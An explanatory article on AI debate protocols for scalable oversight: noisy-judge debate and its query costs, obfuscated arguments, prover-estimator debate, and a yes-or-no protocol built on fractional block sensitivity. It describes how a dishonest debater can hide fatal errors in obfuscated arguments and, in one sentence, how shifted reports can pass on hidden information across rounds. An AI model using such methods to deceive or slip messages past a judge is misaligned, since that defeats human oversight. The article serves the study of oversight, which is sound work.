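Theorem 6.2 covers any yes-or-no question that a K-Lipschitz machine decides in T steps, with oracle queries up to l bits long. The debate has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. The honest debaters take O(K²T log T) time. The judge takes O(K² + l log T) time and makes O(K²) oracle queries.

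One reason the guarantee isn't stronger is that a debate without an abort produces a single run of M, including the randomness in the experts' answers, and doesn't calculate how often M outputs yes. If M outputs yes in 67% of its runs, two honest debaters will also reach yes about 67% of the time.

The proof in the paper's appendix sets d to 150K, rounded up, and measures every error in fractions of 1/d. The last column gives the values for K = 1, where d is 150.

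| | In terms of d | For K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely limit on error in an honest Alice's report | 1/(8d) | 0.08 percentage points |
| Likely limit on error in the judge's estimate | 1/(8d) | 0.08 points |
| Judge rejects a report this far from the judge's estimate | 1/(4d) | 0.17 points |
| Honest Bob aborts if a report is this far from his estimate | 1/(2d) | 0.33 points |
| Bob almost certainly aborts if a report is this far from the truth | 3/(4d) | 0.5 points |

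Suppose Alice's claim is true and she plays honestly. In each round, she estimates the probability from enough simulated answers that her chance of being off by 1/(8d) or more is at most 1/(50T). The chance that she is off by that much in any of the T rounds is therefore at most 1 in 50. If Bob aborts, her error and the judge's error normally total less than 1/(4d), so she passes at least 98% of the time.

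If Bob never aborts, the transcript is a genuine run of M, but with an oracle whose probabilities are the ones Alice reported. This oracle differs from the real one by less than 1/d on every question. By the Lipschitz condition, the chance of a yes answer therefore changes by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. Alice wins with probability at least

(2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)² ≈ 0.634,

which is above 3/5.

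Suppose Alice's claim is false and Bob plays honestly. Alice can try to push each probability in the direction that helps her. If she pushes one by 3/(4d) or more, Bob will almost certainly abort, and she then loses at least 98% of the time. If she pushes it by less than 3/(8d), Bob will almost never abort. Between those two values he may or may not abort, but if he does, the judge will probably rule against her.

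The reports that Bob lets stand are therefore almost always within 3/(4d) of the truth, which is three times the judge's tolerance of 1/(4d). Even if Alice shifts every report that far, the chance of a yes answer rises by less than 1/150. A false claim starts with at most a 1/3 chance of yes. Adding 1/150 for Alice's shifts, and 1/25 and 1/50 for sampling mistakes, gives an upper bound of exactly 2/5. Her freedom to shift reports hardly affects the verdict, but Holland and colleagues show that she can use it to pass on hidden information that accumulates over the rounds.

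### What the judge pays

After an abort, the judge asks the oracle the disputed question 192d² ln(100) times, where ln is the natural logarithm. For K = 1, this is about 20 million times, and the tolerance is 1/600. In the caffeine example, Alice's report of 3/4 would pass only if the share of raters who found a flaw was between 74.83% and 75.17%. Bob rarely aborts when both debaters are honest, but he can abort whenever he likes if he is dishonest.

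In the slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the result needs only O(1) queries to human judgement. This is correct when K is a constant, because the number of queries then doesn't grow with the length of the computation. But O(1) doesn't show the size of the constant, which here is 20 million.

The judge's queries grow with K², while M makes at most T queries, so the protocol saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T. With the published constants, the saving starts when M makes more than about 20 million × K² queries. The grading rubric has only hundreds of questions. Theorem 6.2 gives the judge no reason to hold a debate for a rubric of this size, because asking an expert each question once would take fewer queries and give the right yes-or-no verdict at least two thirds of the time, compared with the 3/5 that the debate guarantees.

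Much of the 20 million comes from loose bounds. The proof uses a version of the Chernoff bound, which limits how far the average of many random answers is likely to stray from its true value. A stronger result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the chance that the average of N independent yes-or-no answers is off by s or more as at most

2e^(−2Ns²).

For the same accuracy, this requires a sixth as many answers, or 3.3 million. Setting d = 150K is also stricter than necessary. Repeating the proof with d = 20K and Hoeffding's inequality gives about 59,000 answers for K = 1, with completeness of 0.59 and soundness of 0.44. These figures come from a recalculation, not a published theorem. The number of answers still grows as K², so the evenly split majority vote, with K = 8, would need nearly 4 million.

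The constants in the Lean proof differ from the published ones, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the Lean version if in doubt. The 20 million is therefore best treated as specific to the published proof, not as a requirement of noisy debate in general. Both proofs give the same overall guarantee. The Lean theorem gives 3/5 for completeness and 3/5 for soundness, and Irving explains that both are probabilities that the right side wins. A false claim therefore wins at most 2/5 of the time, as in the paper. Irving adds that it only matters that both probabilities are above one half.

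*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the guide to the Lean code, explains that the proof covers correctness and counts only oracle queries towards running time. The formal theorem is slightly stronger than the paper's because it requires the Lipschitz condition only for the input under debate, not for every input. For example, if a grading rubric is stable for a clear report but unstable for a borderline one, the formal theorem still applies to the clear report.

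If each debate is right exactly 60% of the time, a judge who takes the majority result needs about 67 debates to be right 95% of the time. By aborting every time, Bob could force the judge to sample in all of them.

The sampling also assumes that answers are independent, even when the same question is repeated. There aren't enough qualified people to give twenty million independent opinions on a study's methods. If the oracle represents a fixed panel of forty experts who never change their minds, the judge can find the exact share by asking each expert once. This doesn't work if the forty are only a sample from a larger population whose opinion the judge wants.

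### An eight-bit grade

Theorem 6.2 ends in a single bit, but the same method can draw a grade from 0 to 255. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole grade is a product of eight probabilities, each of which depends on the earlier bits:

P(b₁b₂…b₈) = P(b₁) × P(b₂ | b₁) × … × P(b₈ | b₁…b₇).

The vertical bar means "given". In each of eight rounds, Alice reports the probability that the next bit is 1 given the bits so far, and the debaters draw that bit.

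For the report that half the graders give 100 and half give 200, Alice reports 0.5 for the first bit. Once that bit is drawn, the other seven are certain. If it is 0, she reports 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, which gives 01100100, or 100. If it is 1, she reports 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives 11001000, or 200. The fourteen other grades that could come from drawing each bit separately cannot appear.

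A full description of how the graders might mark a report takes 255 probabilities, one for each possible string of earlier bits. In any one debate, Alice states only the eight along the path that the draws follow, and she doesn't know that path in advance.

Now suppose each of Alice's probabilities may be off by up to δ. As with the two oracles, we can draw one grade from her probabilities and another from the true ones, using the same random number for both in each round. If the two grades have agreed so far, their next bits differ with probability at most δ, so the chance that they differ anywhere in the eight rounds is at most 8δ. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of grades, is therefore also at most 8δ.

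To keep that distance within 0.05, δ has to be at most 0.05/8, or 0.00625. The debate then gives a grade above 128, or in any other range, with a probability within 5 percentage points of the graders' own. By Hoeffding's inequality, the judge can estimate one probability to within 0.00625, with 95% confidence, from

ln(40) / (2 × 0.00625²) ≈ 47,000 answers.

Bob can abort only once, so the judge pays this for one disputed bit and not for eight.

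The judge needs a closer estimate than that to settle the dispute. It has to accept a correct report and reject one that is off by 0.00625, so its own error should be less than half of that. Halving the error takes four times as many answers, or about 189,000. Even this number assumes that honest debaters know the true probabilities exactly. If they only have estimates, the judge has to allow for their errors too, as the thresholds in the table do.

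An error in the first bit can move the grade by up to 255 points, while an error in the last bit can move it by only 1. Summing the worst cases for all eight bits shows that errors of 0.00625 per bit can move the average grade by at most about 3.1 points. If only the average matters, the judge's tolerance can be larger on the last few bits.

### Asking for the next bit

The figure of 47,000 depends on the judge being able to ask the oracle for the next bit given the earlier ones. Suppose the draws have produced 1011 and Bob disputes Alice's probability for the fifth bit. A grade that begins with 1011 is between 176 and 191, and the fifth bit is 1 if the grade is 184 or higher. The judge would have to ask an expert, "Given that you would grade this report between 176 and 191, would you give it at least 184?" An expert who would give the report 90 couldn't sensibly answer this question.

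This problem doesn't arise in the published protocol. The transcript contains the full text of each question for the oracle, such as whether a particular study has a clear flaw. The earlier bits make up that text, so the judge only has to ask the question again. A grading rubric made of small questions works the same way. The problem does arise when an expert grades the report on overall impression, with no written steps between the report and the number.

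The judge can then ask experts for complete grades and discard those that don't begin with 1011. If one grade in sixteen begins that way, the judge needs sixteen times as many answers, or about 755,000 instead of 47,000. For a dispute over the last bit, if one grade in 128 matches the first seven bits, the judge needs about 6 million.

The average number of samples the judge discards depends on how many different beginnings the graders produce. A beginning with probability q multiplies the number of samples the judge needs by 1/q, but the debate reaches that beginning with probability q, so each beginning adds 1 to the average multiplier. If Alice's probabilities are accurate and Bob disputes the last bit in every debate, the average multiplier equals the number of different seven-bit beginnings that occur. For the report with grades of only 100 and 200, that number is 2. It can't exceed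 128 for an eight-bit grade, but the corresponding number for a 256-bit plan could be as large as 2^255.

The judge could accept less accurate probabilities after rare beginnings, because the debate seldom reaches them. This reduces the work needed for a grade but isn't enough for a long plan, whose exact beginning might never occur twice. For a plan, the judge would do better to let Alice commit to the whole text and have M check it.

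Splitting the grade into rubric questions avoids discarding answers, but the debate then checks the grade that the rubric would give, which may differ from the grade an expert would give after reading the whole report. The number of answers also depends on K again, because an error in one small question can affect everything that the rubric calculates from it. With complete grades, the judge discards most of the experts' work to settle one bit, even though every grade could have been used to estimate the average.

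## The case for continuous reports

When only the average grade matters, the judge can check it directly and use every grade that the experts give.

### Checking an average grade

In the simplest protocol, Alice states the average grade that the experts would give, and Bob accepts or disputes it. If he disputes it, the judge asks a random sample of experts to grade the report and compares their average with Alice's number. She wins if the two differ by no more than the tolerance.

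Divide every grade by 255, so that grades run from 0 to 1, and set the tolerance at 0.05, which is 12.75 points on the original scale. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample average falls within 0.05 of the true average with 95% confidence if the judge collects

ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 740 grades.

Alice wins at least 95% of the time if she reports the true average, and loses at least 95% of the time if she is off by more than 0.10. If her error is between 0 and 0.10, she may win or lose. To reject every report that is off by more than 0.05, a judge has to halve both the permitted gap and the sampling error, which takes about 2,950 grades.

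The figure of 740 allows for the worst case, where half the experts give 0 and half give 255. If the grades have a standard deviation of only 20 points, about ten grades are enough for the same accuracy, though the judge has to know or estimate that spread. A tolerance of two points instead of 12.75 could require 30,000 grades. Bob can reduce the work a little by saying whether Alice's number is too high or too low. The judge then has to guard against sampling error in only one direction, which takes 600 grades instead of 740.

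Checking the grade bit by bit took about 47,000 answers to reach the same figure of 0.05. That is 64 times as many, because each bit's probability had to be eight times as accurate.

But the bit-by-bit protocol checks the whole distribution of grades, while the 740 grades check only its average, which doesn't show whether the experts agree. The average-grade protocol also can't check an exact string. If the right grade is 183, Alice can say 175 and usually win. And the protocol doesn't work for contracts or computer programs, because they can't be meaningfully averaged.

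Alice can describe more of the distribution without giving the judge more work. For each grade from 0 to 254, she states the share of experts who would give that grade or a lower one. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error in all of these shares at once, and the bound is the same as Hoeffding's for a single average. The judge can therefore use the same 740 grades to check all 255 shares to within 0.05. If the experts are split evenly between 100 and 200, the share jumps to one half at 100 and to one at 200, which makes the disagreement obvious. The check can still miss fine detail. Suppose the experts give only even grades, spread thinly over the scale. Alice could move every grade up by one point and pass, even though the last bit would always be wrong.

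One grade per dispute is enough when the aim is to train the debaters rather than to certify a number. Suppose Bob says that Alice's report of 0.72 is too high. The judge asks one randomly chosen expert for a grade, then adds 0.72 minus that grade to Bob's reward and subtracts the same amount from Alice's. If the grade is above 0.72, Bob loses and Alice gains. On average, Bob gains the amount by which Alice overstated the experts' average grade, and if her report is accurate, he gains nothing by disputing it in either direction. The result of a single dispute is noisy, but the noise averages out over many debates.

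This assumes that an expert can grade the report directly. Having 740 people read a hundred pages each is expensive, and some work is too difficult for any person to grade as a whole. Alice then has to break her claim into smaller claims that a person can judge, and if she is dishonest, she can choose a breakdown that favors her.

### Errors that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems. Barnes and Christiano chose judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the problems would be hard for them. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and as far as they could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics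 question they had studied.

Factoring gives a simple example. Let N be the product of two large secret primes. A fast test shows N is not prime, so both debaters know it has factors, but no publicly known method finds them in a reasonable time. Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into eight ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows exactly one of these eight claims is false. If he could find the false claim each time Alice divided the range again, he would eventually factor N. In the 2018 game he has to point to a range, and if the factor is equally likely to be in any of them, he guesses right one time in eight. He would guess right ten times in a row in about one in a billion debates.

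Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because Bob could explain why Alice's argument looks suspicious. They also give a general recipe, in which Alice defends a false claim F. She picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, exactly one of these two steps is false, but Bob can't say which without knowing whether A is true. Alice then uses a new statement of the same kind to split each step in two, which gives four steps, one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 steps, and each has less than a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

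The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because honest arguments can look the same. In the physics debates, two honest arguments each had around 30 steps, with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. A dishonest opponent can say that such an argument probably contains an error that nobody can locate, which is also what an honest debater has to say about an obfuscated argument. A step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one.

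Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only arguments in which random checking would find an error. Such an argument has to be short, or robust enough that only many errors could overturn it. Doubly efficient debate avoids this restriction only because Alice has to write out every step.

### What Bob can honestly say

Bob can't name the range that contains the factor, but he can state his uncertainty exactly. He gives each of Alice's eight claims a 7/8 chance of being true. If the claims were independent, there would be about a 34% chance that all eight were true, but Bob knows they can't all be true. So he states conditional probabilities. The first claim has probability 7/8. If it is true, the second has probability 6/7, and so on down to the eighth, which has probability 0 if the other seven are true. These probabilities multiply to 0, which agrees with what Bob knows about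 N. Barnes and Christiano had already asked debaters to condition their answers on earlier ones for this reason.

Now Alice has to find something wrong with Bob's numbers. Suppose she picks a range and bets that 7/8 is too low, using the payment rule from the average-grade protocol. If that claim is true, she gains 1/8. If it is false, she loses 7/8. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so her average gain is

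7/8 × 1/8 − 1/8 × 7/8 = 0.

Betting that 7/8 is too high also gives an average of 0. Alice now has to find the error, and she can't.

For any particular N, the factor is in one range, and Alice can get lucky. Her gain averages 0 only over many such numbers, with the factor in different places. The published guarantee for this kind of debate is also an average over questions, so it doesn't ensure the right result on each one.

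The judge has to score each debater by the size of their error, not just name a winner. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. Bob says 98% and Alice says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the true outcome the higher probability wins, Alice wins 98% of the time by exaggerating. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored their debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true outcome. With natural logarithms, Alice's exaggeration raises her score by 0.02 when the claim is true and lowers it by 5.3 when it is false, an average loss of about 0.09.

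### The rules of prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues built a full protocol from this idea in their 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate. The paper's first version had an error in its main theorem, which they corrected in July 2026, and the details below follow the corrected version. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob makes the continuous reports, which Alice makes in the noisy-judge protocol.

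1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. She breaks the claim into q smaller claims. An agreed rule gives the answer to the claim once the answers to the smaller claims are known.
4. Bob gives a probability to every possible combination of answers to the smaller claims.
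5. The judge draws one combination at random using Bob's probabilities and applies the rule, which gives 1 for yes or 0 for no. If Alice said "too low", she gains this result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she gains the reverse, and if she said "about right", she gains nothing.
6. Alice picks one of the smaller claims. It becomes the current claim, with the probability that Bob's numbers imply for it, and they return to step 2.
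7. After d rounds of splitting, the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. The person's answer replaces the random draw, and Alice gains or loses as before.

The debate is zero-sum. Step 5 checks only that Bob's new numbers agree with his old one, so it needs no human judgement, and a whole debate uses one human answer, at the last step. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for that answer, so Alice can't tailor it to the dispute.

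The payments grow by a factor of ρ each round, and the last has a weight of 1. Alice also receives an opening payment of 1/ρ^(d+1) if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

### Why lying doesn't pay for Bob

Suppose Alice truthfully claims that the report deserves a grade of at least 128. She offers five lines of evidence, all of them sound, and a rule that the claim holds if at least three are sound. Bob dishonestly gives the claim a probability of 0.3, and Alice says this is too low.

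If Bob now gives accurate probabilities for the five lines of evidence, the rule returns yes and Alice collects 0.7 times the weight for that round. To stay consistent with 0.3, he has to give a 70% probability that at least three lines fail. The expected number of failures is then at least 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, so he must give at least one line a failure probability of 2.1/5 = 0.42 or more. Alice picks that line and says that Bob's probability that it holds is too low.

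Bob's error has shrunk from 0.7 to 0.42, but if ρ is 5/3, the next round's payments are 5/3 as large, and 0.42 × 5/3 is 0.7 again. He gains nothing by waiting, and at the end a person answers and he can't avoid paying. His false 0.3 reduced Alice's opening payment, but by only 3/5 of what it costs him later. His best reply to an honest Alice is to tell the truth from the start, which leaves her with the opening payment.

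This works because Alice's argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for each smaller claim is within ε of the right answer, the rule gives the wrong result with probability at most ρε, however Bob correlates the claims. For the rule that three of five must hold, ρ is 5/3. If the rule requires all five and all five are true, Bob can say that exactly one fails, with each equally likely. He is then off by only 0.2 on each claim, but the rule always gives the wrong result, so ρ is 5. Complexity theorists call this quantity fractional block sensitivity.

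The earlier definition of stability covered small changes in conditional probabilities, and the corrected one covers small changes in each claim's overall probability. When Bob says that exactly one of five lines fails, no overall probability is off by more than 0.2. But the conditional probability that the fifth line is sound if the first four are is 0 when it should be 1, so the earlier definition didn't restrict this kind of report.

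Only an honest Alice needs stability. If every argument she can find for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't tell true claims from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable.

### Why lying doesn't pay for Alice

When Alice is dishonest, Bob needs probabilities that she can't tell apart from the truth. Suppose a test receives a question and answers to Alice's smaller claims, where the answers are either the true ones or a random draw from Bob's probabilities. Bob's probabilities are *computationally indistinguishable* from the truth if, for every test Alice could run with a modest amount of computing, the results for the two kinds of answers differ by less than δ on average over the questions.

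Alice's payment in each round is a test of this kind. If she could regularly tell when Bob's probabilities were too high or too low, her winnings would distinguish them from the truth. So, apart from her opening payment, she gains less than 2δ per round on average.

To prove that Bob can find such probabilities with a reasonable amount of computing, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with arbitrary ones. If one of Alice's tests distinguishes them from the truth, they adjust the probabilities to reduce the difference, then look for another test that can tell them apart. This procedure is called online gradient descent, and by a standard result it stops after about 2^q/δ² corrections. Each correction uses one of Alice's tests, so Bob's strategy consults copies of Alice and needs a limited amount of computing beyond hers.

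Nobody can run this procedure, because every correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but training still has to find one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on ordinary training methods that approach the right kind of equilibrium.

### The theorem and its costs

The guarantee has two parts. In both, n is the length of the question in bits.

- *Completeness.* Suppose Alice can answer all the smaller claims on at least a share 1 − ε of questions, and her arguments are ρ-stable on at least the same share. Then on at least 1 − 2ε of questions, an honest Alice receives an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
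- *Soundness.* For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff below P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is as small as we like. Bob needs a circuit of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²), which can call Alice at each gate.

Alice's payoff therefore falls with every question she gets wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that when η = ε/ρ^(d+1), she answers less than a 5ε fraction of the questions incorrectly at equilibrium.

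The resources needed depend heavily on ρ. If each claim splits into five and the debate lasts ten rounds, there are 5^10, or about 9.8 million, smallest claims, and the person judges only one of them.

| | Three of five must hold | All five must hold |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 5/3 | 5 |
| Honest Alice's guaranteed average payoff | about 1/276 | about 1/49 million |
| Growth in the bound on Bob's size per extra round | about 2.8 times | about 25 times |
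| Growth in the number of smallest claims per extra round | 5 times | 5 times |

A payoff of 1/276 is small compared with a last payment of up to 1, so training needs many debates before honesty shows a clear advantage. A payoff of 1/49 million is useless in practice.

The bound on Bob's size is also very large. With three of five and ε = 0.01, it is about 10^16 for each bit of the question, ignoring constant factors. A far smaller Bob could check all 9.8 million smallest claims. The bound grows more slowly than the number of claims, so in much deeper debates it would fall below the size needed to check them all, but this never happens if all five lines must hold. These figures are calculated from the published bound, and a trained Bob might be much smaller. The factor 2^(3q) comes from having Bob give a probability to every combination of answers, so q has to stay small.

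The equilibrium is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Alice must commit first because Bob's strategy is built from hers. To imitate this in training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

Li and colleagues consider this much weaker than a dominant strategy and say that training for dominant strategies is more stable. Their October 2026 protocol covers the same class of problems, makes honesty a dominant strategy, and gives a guarantee for each question. Alice answers each smaller claim in that protocol with yes or no. Continuous reports were the first way around obfuscated arguments in stable debates, but they are no longer the only one.

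### From yes or no to a grade

The theorem covers yes-or-no questions, but a short derivation extends it to grades when the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Each training question is whether a random report's grade is at least a random threshold from 1 to 255. For a report with a grade of 183, the right answer is yes for exactly 183 of the 255 thresholds. After training, Alice can grade a new report by answering the question for all 255 thresholds and counting her yes answers.

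Each wrong answer moves the count by at most one point. If Alice answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions incorrectly, her grades are off by less than 5ε × 255 points on average. For ε = 0.01, this bound is 12.75 points, the same as the tolerance of 0.05 in the average-grade protocol. A wrong answer can cause a much larger error when Alice finds the grade with eight successive questions. If she wrongly says that the grade of 183 is below 128, the closest she can get with the other seven questions is 127.

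Stability is also easier to achieve for most thresholds. Suppose the rubric adds up points for many small items. A few mistakes could change whether a grade of 183 reaches 182, but they wouldn't change whether it reaches 60. The theorem allows a share ε of the questions to be unstable, so it can still hold when a few thresholds are close to the true grade.

### Whether stable arguments exist in practice

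In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a shorter account of the first version, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) acknowledge that they haven't settled whether most questions have stable arguments. They suggest supporting each human judgement with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote, as in the example of five lines of evidence. Someone then has to know that the evidence is independent, because five studies that rely on the same faulty dataset can all be wrong together. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

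The protocol also assumes that the debaters have similar abilities. When a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the theory gives both debaters the same heuristics. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on the same post but said that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the paper's title, which implies that the protocol avoids obfuscation, a bit misleading. The 2026 version keeps the title, although its abstract says the protocol mitigates the problem.

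Barnes sees two reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, a new protocol might detect when debaters could easily find a flaw if there were one. The judge could then trust some long, unstable arguments that prover-estimator debate has to reject.

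Irving agreed with her. He said later experiments had been too small to detect the problem, and that he wanted more debates with human participants and datasets designed to test for obfuscation.

Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving on related problems but is not an author of the paper, questioned Barnes's conclusion. He suggested that the result should change the minds of many people who hadn't realised that obfuscation only threatens completeness. Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a completeness problem, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post, where the difficulty was accepting honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones.

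The theorem supports her on this point. It protects the judge from obfuscated arguments, but an honest Alice whose only argument is long and unstable still loses. The corrected definition partly answers another of her objections, that any argument in which errors can accumulate is ruled out. Errors can now grow by a factor of ρ in each round, but the payoff for honesty is then smaller.

Pfau proposed testing how often stable arguments exist by having debaters argue over whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof hidden from the judge. Barnes wanted well-trained judges and a high standard of success, such as very reliably reaching the right answer, rather than just a statistically significant improvement over a baseline. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe the first end-to-end trial of the protocol with language models, on long-context reasoning tasks whose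 answers they could verify.

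## How sensitivity to small errors limits both designs

Prover-estimator debate uses Bob's continuous reports to protect a judge from obfuscated arguments without making Alice write out every step. In October 2026, Li and colleagues showed that yes-or-no claims can give the same protection. In both protocols, the resources required depend on how easily a few errors in the evidence could overturn the conclusion.

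### A protocol with yes-or-no claims

Li and colleagues use the example of an AI agent that has written a quantitative social science paper. Alice defends the paper and Bob looks for flaws. The paper relies on a statistical assumption, which everyone agrees to accept if most published papers in the field are correct and support it. If the field has 99 published papers, that claim splits into 99 smaller ones, one per paper.

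1. Alice answers the main question yes or no.
2. She splits the current claim into q smaller claims and answers each one yes or no. An agreed rule, here a majority vote, has to turn these answers into her answer to the current claim. If it doesn't, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the rule's result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob draws one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each claim matters to the result. It becomes the current claim, and they return to step 2.
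5. After d rounds, the judge asks the oracle about the remaining claim. Alice wins if the oracle agrees with her.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption. If most papers don't support it, the true number is at most 49, so at least 17 of her 66 yes answers are false. Even if Bob doesn't know which answers are false and picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of picking a false one is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%.

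If Alice says that 50 papers support the assumption, a single false answer could overturn the result, and Bob might have only a 1 in 50 chance of picking it. With ρ set at 4, he rejects this argument without looking at any paper. He also rejects the obfuscated argument that N is prime because none of eight ranges contains a factor, since one false claim out of eight would overturn it. An honest Alice can't use that argument even when N is prime, so she has to find a less fragile one.

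### Fractional block sensitivity

A *sensitive block* is a set of Alice's answers with the property that flipping all of them changes the rule's result. To measure sensitivity, give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least 0. For any one answer, the blocks that contain it may weigh at most 1 in total. The *fractional block sensitivity* is the largest total weight that these limits allow:

maximise Σ w_B, subject to Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ 1 for every answer i.

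This is a linear program, and it has a *dual*, a second program with the same optimal value. The dual gives a weight t_i of at least 0 to each answer:

minimise Σ t_i, subject to Σ_{i in B} t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the maximum as a packing number and the minimum as a hitting number. The packing number measures how many sensitive blocks fit together without using any answer too often. The hitting number measures how much weight it takes to hit every block. Bob draws answer i to check with probability equal to its dual weight t_i divided by the sum of all the weights.

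When Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support the assumption, any 17 of her yes answers form a sensitive block. A weight of 1/17 on each yes answer gives every such block a total of 1, so the dual value is at most 66/17, or about 3.9. Spreading weight evenly over all the blocks of 17 gives a matching lower bound, so the value is exactly 66/17. Li and colleagues give 4 for a two-thirds majority, which is the limit as the number of papers grows.

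| Agreed rule | Alice's answers | Fewest errors that change the result | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 claims must hold | 66 yes, 33 no | 17 | about 3.9 |
| Most of 99 claims must hold | 50 yes, 49 no | 1 | 50 |
| All n claims must hold | n yes | 1 | n |
| All n claims must hold | one no, the rest yes | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows use the same rule, but the sensitivity is n in one and 1 in the other. If Alice says that all n claims hold, the error could be in any of them, but if she says that a particular one fails, Bob only has to check that one.

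If Bob has to show his working, he can't dishonestly reject a good argument just by calling it sensitive. He must list sensitive blocks with weights that total more than ρ, and he never needs more than q blocks. For the 50 papers, he lists each yes answer as its own block with weight 1. Finding the weights can be difficult, because a rule with 99 inputs may have close to 2^99 sensitive blocks. A simple formula gives the weights for a majority vote, but for an arbitrary rule Bob may only be able to calculate them when q is small.

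### How often Bob catches a lie

If Alice's main answer is false, she loses a debate of d rounds with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever she does.

Applying the rule to her answers to the smaller claims gives her false answer to the current claim, while applying it to the correct answers gives the true one. The answers she got wrong therefore form a sensitive block. By the definition of the dual, the weights in this block add up to at least 1. All the weights add up to at most ρ, or Bob would have rejected the argument. He therefore draws one of her false answers with probability at least 1/ρ. That answer becomes the current claim, so the same reasoning applies to the next round. After d rounds, the chance that she is defending a false claim, or has already lost, is at least 1/ρ^d. The judge then asks the oracle, which contradicts her if her claim is false.

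With 99 smaller claims per split and five rounds, there are 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4, one debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/1,024. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that she lied. Repeating the debate 1,024 times catches a lie about 63% of the time, and about 3,070 debates catch it 95% of the time, with one human answer needed per debate.

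An honest Alice is certain never to lose only if she answers every smaller claim correctly and the oracle makes no mistakes. If raters err at random in 1% of their answers, she will almost certainly lose at least one of the 3,070 debates. The judge can greatly reduce this risk by putting each question to five raters and taking the majority answer. If their errors are independent, an honest Alice then has about a 97% chance of losing none of the debates, but this requires about 15,000 human answers. A majority vote doesn't help when raters are evenly split, and continuous reports still have an advantage in that case.

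### Why both protocols accept the same arguments

In the corrected version of their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers is at most ρ.

In prover-estimator debate, a dishonest Bob wants to overturn a true claim while keeping his probability for each smaller claim within ε of the truth. For each sensitive block, he chooses a probability that the answers in that block, and no others, are wrong. No single answer may be wrong with probability above ε, so the blocks that contain it can have a total probability of at most ε. Dividing these probabilities by ε gives the weights w_B. His maximum probability of overturning the result is therefore ε times the fractional block sensitivity.

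The maximum therefore describes how well a dishonest Bob can hide an error in his probabilities, while the dual describes how well an honest Bob can search for an error in Alice's answers. Because the two programs have the same optimal value, an argument too fragile for one protocol is also too fragile for the other.

The Lipschitz constant K in the noisy-judge protocol measures something similar to stability, but the oracle in that protocol draws its answers independently. Stability also covers errors that always occur together, such as those in 17 papers that rely on the same faulty dataset.

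The two protocols also need a similar number of debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that prover-estimator debate produces a useful training signal after about ρ^d debates. The protocols differ much more in the work Bob has to do. With 99 papers, the factor of 2^(3q) in the bound on the estimator's size has 90 digits. In the yes-or-no protocol, Bob picks one of the 66 papers at random.

### A guarantee for each question

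The soundness guarantee of prover-estimator debate is an average over questions, so it doesn't limit which ones Alice gets wrong. If she is wrong about one report in a thousand, her average payoff hardly changes, even if that report approves an unsafe drug.

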